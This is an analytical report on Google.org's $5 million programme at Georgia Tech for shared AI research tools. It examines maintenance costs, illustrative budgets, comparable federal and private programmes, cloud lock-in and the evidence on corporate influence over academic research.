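Shared tools need attention for as long as people use them, because new versions of other software can break them, security flaws need fixing, and users ask questions. According to Stewart and colleagues, NSF grants for running national machines typically last six years, so a tool that lasts longer will have to move to another machine at least once. When ACCESS replaced XSEDE, the login system and the rules for awarding computer time also changed.

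The UW Scientific Software Engineering Center, the University of Washington's counterpart to Georgia Tech's centre, does not maintain software long term. In a call for AI projects, it offered to work with research teams for one or two academic quarters. It recommended that each team name someone with the technical skills to maintain the software afterwards, or preferably a community of developers. This may work well at a large university, but a small college may have nobody with those skills, which could be why it needed help. A doctoral student may be able to do the job, but will eventually leave.

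If each of Georgia Tech's 15 tools needs one month of an engineer's time a year, maintaining them would take the equivalent of 1.25 full-time jobs. XSEDE's budget averaged about $255,000 for each of its 91.8 full-time-equivalent staff, including its other expenses. At that rate, maintenance would cost roughly $320,000 a year. It could cost much more if thousands of people use the tools and ask for help. AI coding agents should make routine repairs cheaper, but not necessarily the checking.

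Neither Google.org nor Georgia Tech has said who will pay after the third year. Georgia Tech could cover the cost itself, find another grant or charge the institutions that use the tools. If 25 institutions split $320,000, each would pay about $13,000. A large university could easily afford this, but the charge might drive away the colleges that the programme is most meant to reach. Closing the least popular tools would save money, and would affect few people if a small number of tools get most of the use, as happens with gateways.

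### Colleges with fewer resources

National computers are free to use, but research-intensive universities still use most of the computing time. Heavy teaching loads are probably one reason. A professor with several classes a week can't easily leave for a two-day workshop, and may not have a doctoral student to send instead. Hartman and colleagues chose self-paced modules partly because fixed schedules can exclude even very motivated researchers.

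Colleges may also lack staff who can help. XSEDE's Campus Champions advised colleagues at their universities and colleges on using national computers. *Longitudinal evaluation of the XSEDE campus champions fellows program* (Miles, Wernert and DeStefano, 2021) describes a scheme that paired some champions with XSEDE's experts to work on research projects for a year. Georgia Tech could do something similar with the 30 teams it supports. The champion would still be on campus to help other scientists after the visiting engineer left.

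Large datasets are hard to move over a slow network, even with a good gateway. Tools for small colleges should therefore work with small files where possible, or let scientists analyse data already on the supercomputer.

Clark Atlanta University, a historically Black university in Atlanta with nearly 4,000 students, is taking a broader approach. It has a $2.79 million NSF grant to expand its AI teaching and research. Its partner is AI4OPT, an NSF-funded institute at Georgia Tech that uses AI to improve complex decisions in areas such as energy and logistics. According to Georgia Tech (2026), Clark Atlanta now has undergraduate minors and master's programmes in AI and is adding more AI to its doctoral programmes. AI4OPT also trains faculty to use AI in their courses and research.

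Georgia Tech gives no figures for how many researchers at Clark Atlanta use AI or national computers, so it isn't clear yet whether the partnership has changed how they work. But the grant supports one university and is worth more than half of Google.org's entire commitment, which suggests how much a university may need. The new programme couldn't give that much to each of 25 universities. The programme will probably make faster progress at places like Clark Atlanta, which already have AI courses and a partner nearby, than at colleges that have neither.

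### What should count as "actively using" the tools?

Most of Georgia Tech's targets, including the number of people trained, count activity. To check the one that counts use, the 25 to 30 active institutions, the university would need a definition that someone else could apply and get the same answer. For example, it could count an institution if, in the past six months:

- at least three of its researchers had run a shared tool on their own data
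- each of them had done so in at least two different months
- Georgia Tech's staff had not run the jobs for them

The second condition would exclude people who only tried a tool at a workshop. The exact numbers are debatable, and one regular user might be a success at a very small college. Georgia Tech could report classroom use separately, since 30 students completing one assignment is a good result for teaching but doesn't mean anyone is using the tool for research.

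The programme would need to collect data on its users from the start. A gateway normally runs everyone's jobs through one shared account on the supercomputer, so the machine's own records don't identify the users. The gateway has to keep track of them, and 13 of the 25 gateways in White and colleagues' count provided no user information. ARTISAN's login software, Custos, could help link each job to a person and an institution. Tools that scientists download and run on their own computers would be harder to track. For those, Georgia Tech would probably have to rely on surveys, which would have the same problems as the training studies: low response rates and self-reported answers.

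ACCESS says a review panel asked how it had chosen its measures of success and how it would track them over a longer period. Georgia Tech could avoid similar doubts by publishing its definition of success before it starts counting.

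## How far does $5 million go, and how does it compare with other programmes?

Google.org's $5 million would probably pay for 15 modest research grants and about four to six engineers for three years. That is just about enough staff for the work Georgia Tech has promised, as long as researchers get free computing time elsewhere. Many other programmes are far bigger, one of them a thousand times bigger, but they spend most of their money on machines or on research by particular teams. The closest public equivalent, a project to make national computers usable from a web browser, has $9 million.

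### An illustrative budget

Neither side has published a budget, so these figures are assumptions. Suppose each of the 15 funded projects receives $100,000. The grants then take $1.5 million and leave $3.5 million for tools, technical support and training. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, including benefits, three years of one engineer's time cost $600,000, and the programme could afford:

$3,500,000 ÷ $600,000 ≈ 5.8 engineers

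Nothing would be left for travel, workshops, cloud computing or administration.

The $200,000 figure may be too low. Schmidt Sciences' *Solutions Architect, Scientific GPU Compute*, a job advertisement for a specialist in Washington, D.C., lists a salary of $180,000 to $250,000, and benefits are normally extra. Universities tend to pay less, but XSEDE spent an average of about $255,000 a year per staff member, including all expenses.

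Universities also charge grants for overhead, a share of general costs such as buildings, electricity and accounting. Georgia Tech and Google.org haven't said how much overhead the programme will pay. Some private funders strictly limit it. Schmidt Sciences, for example, pays overhead only if it has expressly agreed to, and then no more than 10% of the award. On federal grants, research universities often charge overhead of 50% or more on most direct costs, though they usually exempt much of the money they pass on to other institutions.

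Here is what happens to the basic budget when one assumption changes at a time:

| Change | Left for engineers | Engineers for three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.5 million | 5.8 |
| Project grants of $50,000 | $4.25 million | 7.1 |
| Project grants of $200,000 | $2 million | 3.3 |
| $500,000 for workshops, travel and cloud computing | $3 million | 5.0 |
| Overhead of 10% of the whole award | $3 million | 5.0 |
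| Overhead of 50% on everything except the project grants | $2.33 million | 3.9 |
| Engineers cost $255,000 a year | $3.5 million | 4.6 |

Several of these could easily apply at once. With $500,000 of other expenses, 10% overhead and the higher staff cost, the programme could afford only 3.3 engineers.

Even 5.8 engineers would have no time left to help the 15 funded projects. Three months of help for each supported team would take 2.5 engineers, and six months of work on each of the 15 tools would take another 2.5. The remaining 0.8 would have to train more than 300 people and maintain the finished tools.

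The work may take less time than this. ARTISAN can build on software it already has, such as Airavata and Cybershuttle, and AI coding agents should speed up the programming. Some of the centre's existing staff could also contribute while other grants pay their salaries. Without such savings, Georgia Tech would probably have to give the supported teams less than three months each.

The payment schedule is awkward for hiring. After $500,000 for the first five project grants, the first-year payment of $2.25 million would cover 8.75 engineers for a year. The later payments average $1.375 million, which would cover about 4.4. Georgia Tech could save part of the first payment for later years, if Google.org allows it. Recruiting usually takes months, so some of that money may go unspent in the first year anyway.

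### What if the programme had to pay for GPUs?

The basic budget includes no computing time, and the programme couldn't afford much. GPU rental prices vary with the chip, the provider and the length of the contract, so $4 an hour is another assumption rather than a market price. If each of the 45 or so groups used 5,000 GPU-hours in total, the bill would be:

45 × 5,000 × $4 = $900,000

That would pay for 1.5 engineers for three years. At $2 an hour the bill would be $450,000, and at $8 it would be $1.8 million. If the groups each used 44,000 hours, the average for recent large projects on national machines, they would need about $7.9 million at $4 an hour, more than Google.org's whole commitment.

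The programme makes financial sense because the NSF has already paid for the hardware, so Google.org's $5 million can go on staff, who are harder to fund from a grant for machines. Spending the money on chips wouldn't help. The NSF's original $20 million award for Nexus covered a machine with 464 GPUs, and at that price $5 million would buy a quarter of the machine and leave nothing for staff to run it.

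### Google.org's other science grants

Georgia Tech's $5 million doesn't seem to come from either of Google.org's two recent funds for AI in science. Google's *We’re announcing the 12 recipients of our AI for Science fund* lists the winners of a $20 million fund, announced in January 2026. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with the power of AI* lists the 17 winners of the $36 million Impact Challenge, and Georgia Tech is on neither list. Awards averaged about $1.7 million in the first fund and $2.1 million in the second, so Georgia Tech's $5 million is more than twice the average in either.

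Most winners are working on specific scientific problems. A team led by the University of Texas at Austin will use its award to study stellarators, which are fusion reactors shaped like a twisted doughnut. Simulating a new design is slow and expensive, so the team will build AI models that approximate the simulation much faster (Severson, 2026, in *In Brief*). This could eventually lower the cost of building fusion power plants.

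The Impact Challenge offered more kinds of help than Georgia Tech has described. Under the rules in *Google.org Impact Challenge*, each winner would receive from $500,000 to $3 million or more, to spend within 36 months. Winners could also get six months of part-time help from Google employees and credits for Google's cloud, and they didn't have to use Google's AI models. Google (2026) opened the competition in February with $30 million, and the total had risen to $36 million by the time Johnson announced the winners on 14 October.

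The Georgia Tech programme would have been an odd entry because it is a national service that trains and supports scientists in any field, with no single research question. Applicants had to address an important unanswered question, mainly in health and life sciences or in climate and the environment, and the challenge funded specific projects rather than an organisation's general running costs. The judges valued new tools and platforms, though, so a single workflow for predicting protein structures might have qualified.

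The results also show that such competitions tend to favour well-equipped institutions. Eight of the 17 winners are in the United States, and seven of those are large research universities. Three of the seven (UC San Diego, UT Austin and the University of Pittsburgh) run or jointly run national supercomputing centres. The judges looked for expert teams that already had access to data and computing, so researchers without those advantages would have struggled to compete, however good their ideas were.

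Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says Google.org gave it $2 million to make scientific research more accessible. CSET's project uses language models to organise information about research, such as which fields are growing, rather than helping scientists run AI on their own data. No other university seems to have a Google.org grant like Georgia Tech's, although Google.org may have made some with little publicity.

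### Federal programmes with similar aims

The main federal programme of this kind is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), to which Nexus will contribute. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot, which began in 2024, has supported more than 800 research projects with help from more than 25 companies and nonprofits. Georgia Tech's roughly 45 groups would equal about 6% of that total. The count excludes researchers who applied without success or never applied, so it doesn't measure unmet demand.

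NAIRR is now becoming permanent. In September 2026 the NSF announced an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will get $35 million over five years (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, none of that money can be spent on buying computers or on research projects. Just coordinating NAIRR will therefore cost about $7 million a year, four times what Google.org will spend on Georgia Tech in an average year.

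The centre and the Georgia Tech programme will both offer user support and training. There is probably enough need for both, but they could easily duplicate each other's introductory courses. Georgia Tech could avoid this by listing its tools on the NAIRR portal and concentrating on help that a national service can't give everyone, such as months of an engineer's time.

The NSF also funds projects that are closer in size to Georgia Tech's:

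- The Interactive Discovery Laboratory has $9 million over three years to give researchers one browser-based system for several national computing centres and two cloud platforms. Bruch (2026), in *New NSF Interactive Discovery Laboratory Includes Team from San Diego Supercomputer Center*, describes a team from several institutions, led by UCLA.
- The National Data Platform has $24.5 million over five years to make scientific data easier to find and analyse, wherever they are stored, according to Bruch (2026).
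- CloudBank 2.0, which gives researchers access to commercial clouds, aims to support about 500 projects a year for five years. Researchers apply through ACCESS and the NAIRR pilot, according to the NSF.

The Interactive Discovery Laboratory is the closest match to the Georgia Tech programme. It has nearly twice as much money over the same length of time, and its purpose overlaps with ARTISAN's Cybershuttle. Georgia Tech's money must also cover 15 research grants and a large training programme. If either ARTISAN or the laboratory could reuse parts of the other's system, both teams would have fewer login systems and job scripts to maintain. The National Data Platform could also help with the shortage of data, which Georgia Tech's plans don't address.

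Regional hubs may matter more to small colleges. In August 2026 the NSF announced a $100 million programme that will bring together universities, state and local governments, companies and philanthropies to share AI computing in their area. It will start with ten hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). If the $100 million were split evenly among them, each would get $10 million, twice Google.org's commitment, to serve one state or region. A hub could also give Georgia Tech a local partner that knows which colleges need help.

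### Horizon and the Genesis Mission

Two other federal efforts are much larger. One is Horizon, the NSF-funded supercomputer in Texas, which has 4,000 GPUs, nearly nine times as many as Nexus. In November 2026 it ranked 24th among the world's supercomputers on a standard test of speed, and its operators will add ordinary processors in early 2027. According to Yarbrough, the NSF calls Horizon its largest investment in computing so far.

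Horizon's first users are what Yarbrough calls "the nation's leading researchers". That is reasonable for a new machine, since experienced users can find faults and get results without much help, but it is almost the opposite of the Georgia Tech programme's aim. When Horizon opens more widely, it will still be of little use to a scientist who can't get a program to run on 8 GPUs, let alone 4,000.

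The Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, is larger still. In July 2026 the department announced the first 278 projects, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, put federal commitments at more than $5 billion. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, counts more than 340 consortium members, including 142 universities and 157 companies.

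Georgia Tech (2026) announced that the Energy Department had chosen it for seven Genesis awards. The university will lead two of them, one on using AI to study single cells for biological manufacturing and one on software that would help small nuclear reactors run themselves. It will work with other institutions on the remaining five, which cover subjects such as floods, fusion plants and computer memory. The awards still depend on negotiations and available funds. All seven are research projects on specific problems, so they serve a different purpose from the Google.org programme, although Georgia Tech says researchers from IDEaS are taking part in some of them.

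*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come out of the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that Kratsios told Congress total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion therefore isn't all extra money for science, and some scientists may gain an AI grant while their colleagues lose ordinary ones.

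### What is happening to the NSF's budget?

The NSF pays for most of the free computing the programme will rely on, and for much of the research its users do. The agency's research account has $7,176.5 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in 2024. Google.org's $5 million equals about six hours of that funding.

Although the total stayed flat, Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that the NSF's six traditional research divisions lost $860 million, or 16%, over those two years. Funding fell by 40% in the social sciences, 27% in biology and 22% in the geosciences. Funding for the technology and innovation division grew by 46%, and most of the rest of the money went to running costs, polar research and activities that span several divisions. In July, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in grants that the NSF had held up.

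The NSF's budget for next year is still undecided. In November, Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase, while House appropriators had backed a 20% cut, according to McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. A temporary funding measure runs out on 11 December, as Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes. A 20% cut to the NSF's research account would remove about $1.4 billion a year, nearly 290 times Google.org's entire commitment.

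This matters for the programme because free tools don't pay for the rest of a project. An ecologist who loses a grant may have no field data to analyse and no student to analyse them. The Georgia Tech programme is far too small to make up for a deep cut. Such a cut could make free expert help more valuable to researchers who still have funding, but there would be fewer of them.

### Private programmes

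The largest private programme also concentrates on machines. In November 2026 Schmidt Sciences awarded $334 million to NCSA, Georgia Tech's partner on Nexus, based in Illinois. The centre will buy and run a supercomputer called Garnet, due to open in mid-2027, as part of the Schmidt Science Computing Network. Johns Hopkins University and the University of Chicago will also contribute computing resources, according to NCSA (2026).

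Garnet's grant is 67 times as large as Google.org's commitment to Georgia Tech, and the two projects could work well together. The network also plans to provide expert support and software that will outlast the machine, so it will need many of the same skills. Garnet will start with Nvidia GPUs of the same generation as those in Nexus, so a tool built for Nexus should need few changes to run there.

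The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy, gives away computing time directly. It says it runs a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia GPUs and has invited biologists to compete for time on it to build models too large for ordinary university computers. This helps teams that already know how to train a large model but is of little use to beginners.

Technology companies often give credits, which researchers can spend only on the company's own services. Microsoft has promised $60 million for the Genesis Mission, as Burt reports. Two-thirds is cloud and AI credits for researchers over three years, and the rest is engineering and other cloud support. The $40 million in tokens and credits from Google Cloud is eight times what Google.org has committed to Georgia Tech. Credits can pay for GPUs and AI models but not the wages of students or programmers. If Google.org's $5 million is cash, as the announcement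 suggests, Georgia Tech can spend it on costs that the larger offers don't cover, such as wages.

Anthropic also has a programme, AI for Science, which it widened in October 2026 to include foundations and research institutions, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*.

The main programmes differ in what scientists receive and in who can take part:

| Programme | Money | What scientists receive | Who can take part |
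|---|---|---|---|
| Google.org at Georgia Tech | $5 million over three years | Grants, tools, expert help, training | US researchers; detailed rules not yet public |
| Google.org Impact Challenge | $36 million over up to three years | Cash, help from Google staff, cloud credits | 17 winners; applications closed in April 2026 |
| NAIRR | $35 million over five years for operations; computing is extra | Computing, data, models, training | US researchers, teachers and students |
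| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | Research funding, data, facilities | Universities, national laboratories and companies |
| Microsoft's support for Genesis | $60 million, including $40 million in credits | Cloud and AI credits, engineering help | Researchers in the Genesis Mission |
| Garnet, in the Schmidt network | $334 million | Computing time, expert help, software | Researchers worldwide, with a share kept for Illinois |

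### Should a funder pay for discoveries or for shared tools?

Google.org's two science funds mostly pay individual teams to answer promising questions, such as how malaria parasites become resistant to drugs. The Georgia Tech programme mostly supports tools, computers, data and skills that many teams can use to answer their own questions.

A discovery grant has a clear purpose and a team responsible for achieving it. Experts can judge the plan beforehand and the result afterwards. The team builds only the software it needs, so it is unlikely to spend a year on something nobody uses. A successful project can also benefit many people outside the team, since a drug that works helps patients even if other scientists can't run the code used to develop it.

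Shared resources can save many teams from wastefully solving the same problem separately. As a rough calculation, if an engineer costs $200,000 a year, a tool that takes six months to build costs $100,000, the same as one of the project grants in the illustrative budget. If the tool saves each team a month of similarly expensive work, worth about $16,700, it covers its cost after six teams have used it. Three years of maintenance, at one month a year, would raise that to nine teams.

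But some tools will fail. If Georgia Tech built and maintained 15 tools and people used only five, each of those five would have to help 27 teams to cover the cost of all 15. A popular tool could do that easily. But the eight small science gateways that reported their users to ACCESS had about 54 users each, and those users may have belonged to far fewer than 27 teams.

The calculation also leaves out the scientific value of the saved time. One important discovery could be worth more than thousands of saved months, but nobody can reliably pick it in advance. Shared tools support work on many questions, including some from researchers who would never win a competition. The Protein Data Bank, for example, was a shared collection long before it made AlphaFold possible, and it would have been hard to justify as a way to produce that system.

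The two approaches overlap. Google.org expects winners from both of its funds to share what they make, and some of the winning projects are themselves shared resources. One is a map of where all 350,000 known plant species grow, and another standardises data from fusion experiments around the world. Georgia Tech will fund 15 research projects alongside its tools.

Georgia Tech could get more from those projects by choosing some whose methods other laboratories also need. Each grant would then pay scientists to test a tool on real data while an engineer was still building it. Choosing only for scientific promise might produce better individual discoveries, but it could leave about six engineers with 15 unrelated problems.

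## What does Google gain, and what does a university risk?

Google will probably gain goodwill from the programme, and perhaps future employees and more scientific software that runs on its chips. Neither Google.org nor Georgia Tech has published any commercial condition on the money, though they haven't published the agreement either. Georgia Tech is too large to depend on $5 million, but the small colleges that adopt its tools could become dependent more easily, especially if a tool runs well only on computers they can use free for a few years.

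### Google's possible interests

The programme's design fits Google.org's stated aim of wider access, since its main computer doesn't belong to Google and most of its targets concern tools, training and support. A company that only wanted customers would probably give away credits for its own cloud, which researchers can't spend elsewhere. But Google can sincerely want wider access to AI and still benefit from providing it.

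Google's most likely benefit is a better reputation. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) list public trust and access to possible future employees among the benefits companies get from working with universities. Good publicity does not by itself harm scientists.

Some companies openly describe recruitment as a goal. Amazon's research partnership with the University of Texas at Austin aims to develop a "sustainable pipeline of research talent", according to UT Austin's *Amazon Teams Up With UT To Establish New Science Hub*. Neither side has mentioned recruitment in connection with the Google.org money. The programme would also be an inefficient way to recruit, since many of the people it trains will be faculty members with permanent jobs.

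Google has a clearer commercial interest in getting scientists used to its chips and cloud. The AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, argues in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to profit from AI because it increases demand for their clouds. The programme itself would add very little to Google's sales, even if Google earned the whole $900,000 estimated earlier for computing. Google could gain more from the habits scientists form, because a scientist who learns to use TPUs may keep renting them for years and teach students to do the same.

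Google.org has combined cash with Google products before. Its $20 million science fund came with $2 million in Google Cloud credits and help from Google's AI teams, according to eWeek's *Google Unleashes $20 Million Power Play to Revolutionize AI Research in Science* (2024). The credits were worth a tenth as much as the cash, so they look more like an extra than the fund's purpose.

Google could also benefit when outside scientists build on its research. In *Bread Upon the Waters*, Shvadron (2025) studied papers that US public companies published between 1990 and 2012. The companies cited only 7% of these papers directly in their own patents, but drew indirectly on another 33% through later research.

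Promising papers attract both outside scientists and company investment, so a simple comparison can't show that one causes the other. Shvadron instead relied on journals grouping papers into issues more or less at random. A paper that appears in the same issue as work by famous authors gets extra attention for reasons unrelated to its quality. When that attention led outsiders to do more follow-on research, the company behind the paper later had better patenting results, kept more of its researchers and hired more academics.

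This is good causal evidence if the grouping is close to random, but it concerns papers rather than grants or software. It suggests that Google could profit from scientists who extend its AI tools, even if it has no say in what they study and they lose nothing.

### A gift or a contract?

Georgia Tech's rules on outside money give some idea of what Google.org could ask for. They distinguish gifts from sponsored agreements. A gift is unconditional. The donor may have expectations but may not control the spending or benefit from the work. A sponsored agreement has at least one of several features, such as binding terms, a detailed budget, stated performance goals, a duty to report results, or rules on who owns copyrights and inventions.

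The Google.org money looks more like a sponsored agreement than a gift because it comes with numerical targets and a three-year schedule. Georgia Tech's *Grants vs. Gifts* (2026) treats the lack of a fixed period as a sign of a gift. Georgia Tech also encourages donors to give to its separate foundation, but according to the announcement, Georgia Tech itself received the money.

None of this is conclusive. Georgia Tech may have set the targets itself, and a press release might not distinguish the university from its foundation. The 2026 guidance also allows "research gifts", which companies and foundations can direct to a particular subject and laboratory or centre.

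If the commitment is a gift, Google.org can't control the spending, but Georgia Tech would usually have no duty to report how it uses the money. A sponsored agreement might require Georgia Tech to submit accounts and results, but Google.org could negotiate rights over what the programme produces.

Companies that sponsor research at Georgia Tech can get substantial rights. The university's *Philanthropic Support for Student and Faculty Fellowships* describes one type of agreement that gives a company the chance to license inventions, and another that gives it some exclusive rights for a set fee. Exclusive rights would be hard to reconcile with tools that scientists can "share and reuse", but nothing suggests that Google.org has asked for such rights.

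Under its rules, Harvard also considers money likely to be a sponsored award if the funder would benefit economically, for example because the project uses the funder's products or services. Connecting researchers with Google's computers might meet that test, particularly if the programme pays for the computing time.

### How laboratories become dependent on a supplier

A laboratory's dependence on a cloud supplier often begins with free computing time. The laboratory writes code that suits the supplier's chips and stores its data in the supplier's cloud. When the free period ends, it must either start paying or rewrite its code and move its data. Cloud companies often charge for moving data out, although they sometimes waive the fee.

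Suppose a laboratory spends $20,000 a year to run a tool on one cloud, and another supplier would charge $14,000 for the same work. Moving the tool would take an engineer a month, which costs about $16,700. The laboratory also has 50 terabytes of data to move, at an assumed $0.10 per gigabyte, or $5,000. The time needed to recover the cost of moving would be:

($16,700 + $5,000) ÷ $6,000 a year ≈ 3.6 years

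A laboratory with a three-year grant would save money by staying with the more expensive supplier. If the tool already ran on both systems, switching would cost only the $5,000 data charge, which the laboratory would recover in ten months.

Many laboratories couldn't afford either price, since most of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no cloud budget. Those laboratories would have to move their work to a free machine such as Nexus or stop using the tool.

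Training can also lead researchers towards one supplier. Amazon Web Services (AWS) backs a free five-week course at the University of Central Florida in autumn 2026. Participants who complete all five assignments receive AWS credits, according to UCF's *Build Cloud AI Skills for Your Research*. The credits let them practise for free, but only on Amazon's cloud. Participants may not become dependent on it, since they could use up the credits and go back to a campus cluster.

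*University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation* (2025), a study of academics who write software for the statistical language R, cites earlier work arguing that large technology firms recruit researchers to strengthen "ecosystem lock-in", where customers find it hard to leave because a company's products work best together. The argument is plausible, but it is mainly about how firms keep out competitors and doesn't quantify what universities lose.

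Social media research is a clearer example of dependence. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) explain in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* that scientists rely on the platforms for data, experiments on real users and even basic facts about how the products work. No other supplier can provide Facebook's internal data. Scientists depend less on any one company for computing, because they can run the same calculation on many companies' machines if the software allows it.

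Nexus is free and publicly funded, which makes it a good alternative to Google for the programme's users. But code that runs only on its Nvidia chips makes scientists dependent on Nvidia. If Georgia Tech's engineers make a tool run on Google's TPUs as well, Google gets a chance to win users from Nvidia, and scientists get a second supplier.

Google's interests would conflict with the scientists' if the engineers neglected the Nvidia version. A tool might run on both systems but be ten times faster on TPUs, or get new features there first. Georgia Tech could reduce this risk by counting a tool towards its target of 15 only if it runs well on a public machine, and by releasing updates for both versions together.

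### Does company money change research?

Worries about company influence extend beyond computing bills. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), an early and much-cited warning, compares technology companies' funding of universities with tobacco companies' funding of them. It identifies four reasons tobacco companies paid for academic research: to appear socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to influence what scientists studied, and to find sympathetic academics whom the industry could use.

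The tobacco industry's research council claimed in 1986 to have spent more than $130 million on independent research, which led to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good, but most had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge, often lawyers, refused to fund proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. In Canada, Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual support for a University of Toronto law conference after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

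In studying technology companies, Abdalla and Abdalla mostly measured the companies' contact with academics. They found that at least two large technology companies had been top-level sponsors of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, every year since 2015. Google had sponsored FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, in all three years they examined. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) repeats another of their findings, that a large majority of the computer science faculty they studied had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

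These figures measure how common the ties are, not whether they changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove the tech companies' intent, because what is known about the tobacco companies' motives comes from documents that lawsuits made public. They argue that company money distorts research whatever the intention. They also point out that Google itself used similar reasoning when it questioned a campaign group's criticism because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group.

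The tobacco comparison is weaker for most projects Georgia Tech is likely to fund, because Google has little to lose from a study of soil bacteria, unlike a tobacco company facing a study of lung cancer. The worry is more serious for research on Google's own products, such as a comparison of TPUs with Nvidia chips or a study of mistakes in its AI models. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone". The instructions were for employees, not grant recipients, but they are a good reason to check that the programme's researchers can publish unfavourable results.

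In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker focuses more on computing power than on grants. She argues that the AI advances of the 2010s came mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few companies, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Academics who need those resources therefore give the companies influence over the field. She warns that this puts critical researchers in a dangerous position and could deprive the public of knowledge about AI's harms.

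The essay argues its case without measuring how often such influence occurs. Its premise is also less true than it was in 2021 for ordinary users, who can now run capable open models themselves. It still applies to researchers who want to train the largest models, since Nexus has room for only a few of them.

### What newer studies measured

Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language and AI from 2000 to 2024. At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65% of them, and in more than a third of those from 2024. They count every such paper as having a conflict of interest, including 1,574 written entirely by company researchers. They stress that a conflict of interest doesn't mean anyone acted on it, and they didn't test whether the papers' findings favoured the companies.

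Funding is closer to what Google.org is offering. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. The share with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the median company-funded one had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

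The study also reports that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding, but this comparison is misleading. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers each have at least 570 citations. The index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the smaller group of company-funded papers would tend to have a higher percentage even if its papers were no better.

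Gnewuch and Ruas also say that the type of funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, based on a correlation of 0.133. The share explained is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives only about 1.8%. By this measure, the association between company funding and citations is weak. It also may not be causal, since companies may choose researchers who would have been highly cited anyway.

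It provides little evidence of an industry echo chamber either. Company-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but this tendency was even stronger among publicly funded and unfunded papers. Company-funded papers cited a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77% of their citations going to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% and 72% for the other two groups.

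Bak-Coleman and colleagues come closest to testing whether companies influence what scientists study. They checked 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed one. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

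Papers with company ties also differed in topic. They were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred studies that blamed users rather than products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the ties changed scientists' interests or the companies chose scientists who already had those interests.

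A company can influence a field without asking anyone to change a result. Suppose 50 scientists study how users behave and 50 study how platforms are designed, and each publishes one paper a year. If a company funds 20 of the first group and doubles their output, research on users grows from 50% to about 58% of the total, even if every paper is honest and accurate.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), a perspective article, argues that technology research needs stronger safeguards because the companies that control the data also provide much of the funding. There is still little evidence on how such funding affects other fields of computing. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that earlier work on conference sponsorship dealt mainly with medicine and public health, often through case studies. The evidence of bias in results is stronger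 in those fields. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis in which nutrition studies fully funded by companies were seven times more likely to reach favourable conclusions than studies without company funding.

For Georgia Tech, the most realistic concern is therefore the choice of projects. Even without any instruction from Google, a panel might favour a protein project that suits TPUs over an equally good ecology project that doesn't. That could be reasonable for a programme meant to test tools on several systems, but it would give Google some influence over who gets help.

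### Georgia Tech's work with Amazon

Georgia Tech also works with Amazon, one of Google's main competitors. On 2 October 2026, a week before the Google.org announcement, Georgia Tech (2026) announced a joint science hub with Amazon, building on a decade of collaboration. Amazon will fund joint research projects, workshops and outreach, but the announcement gives no total. University leaders visited both companies in September.

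The hub is more closely linked to Amazon's business than Google.org's programme is to Google's. It will start with autonomous systems, logistics and low-orbit satellite communications, all areas in which Amazon has commercial interests. Amazon's Tapas Roy hopes the work will improve understanding of systems that "anticipate customer needs". Google.org's programme is open to many fields, and its announcement doesn't tie the research to a Google product.

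Georgia Tech also works with AWS, which helped IDEaS launch a health research course. Working with both Google and AWS gives the university some protection, because it has staff who know both clouds and can compare offers. But it doesn't make the university independent of large technology companies, and a researcher who wants to criticise the whole industry may find two corporate partners more worrying than one.

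But Georgia Tech has plenty of other money. In January it reported ranking second among US universities for federally sponsored research spending. It could afford to refuse $5 million if the conditions were unacceptable. A small college that relied on the programme for its only GPU access and technical help would find it much harder to refuse.

### What would settle the question?

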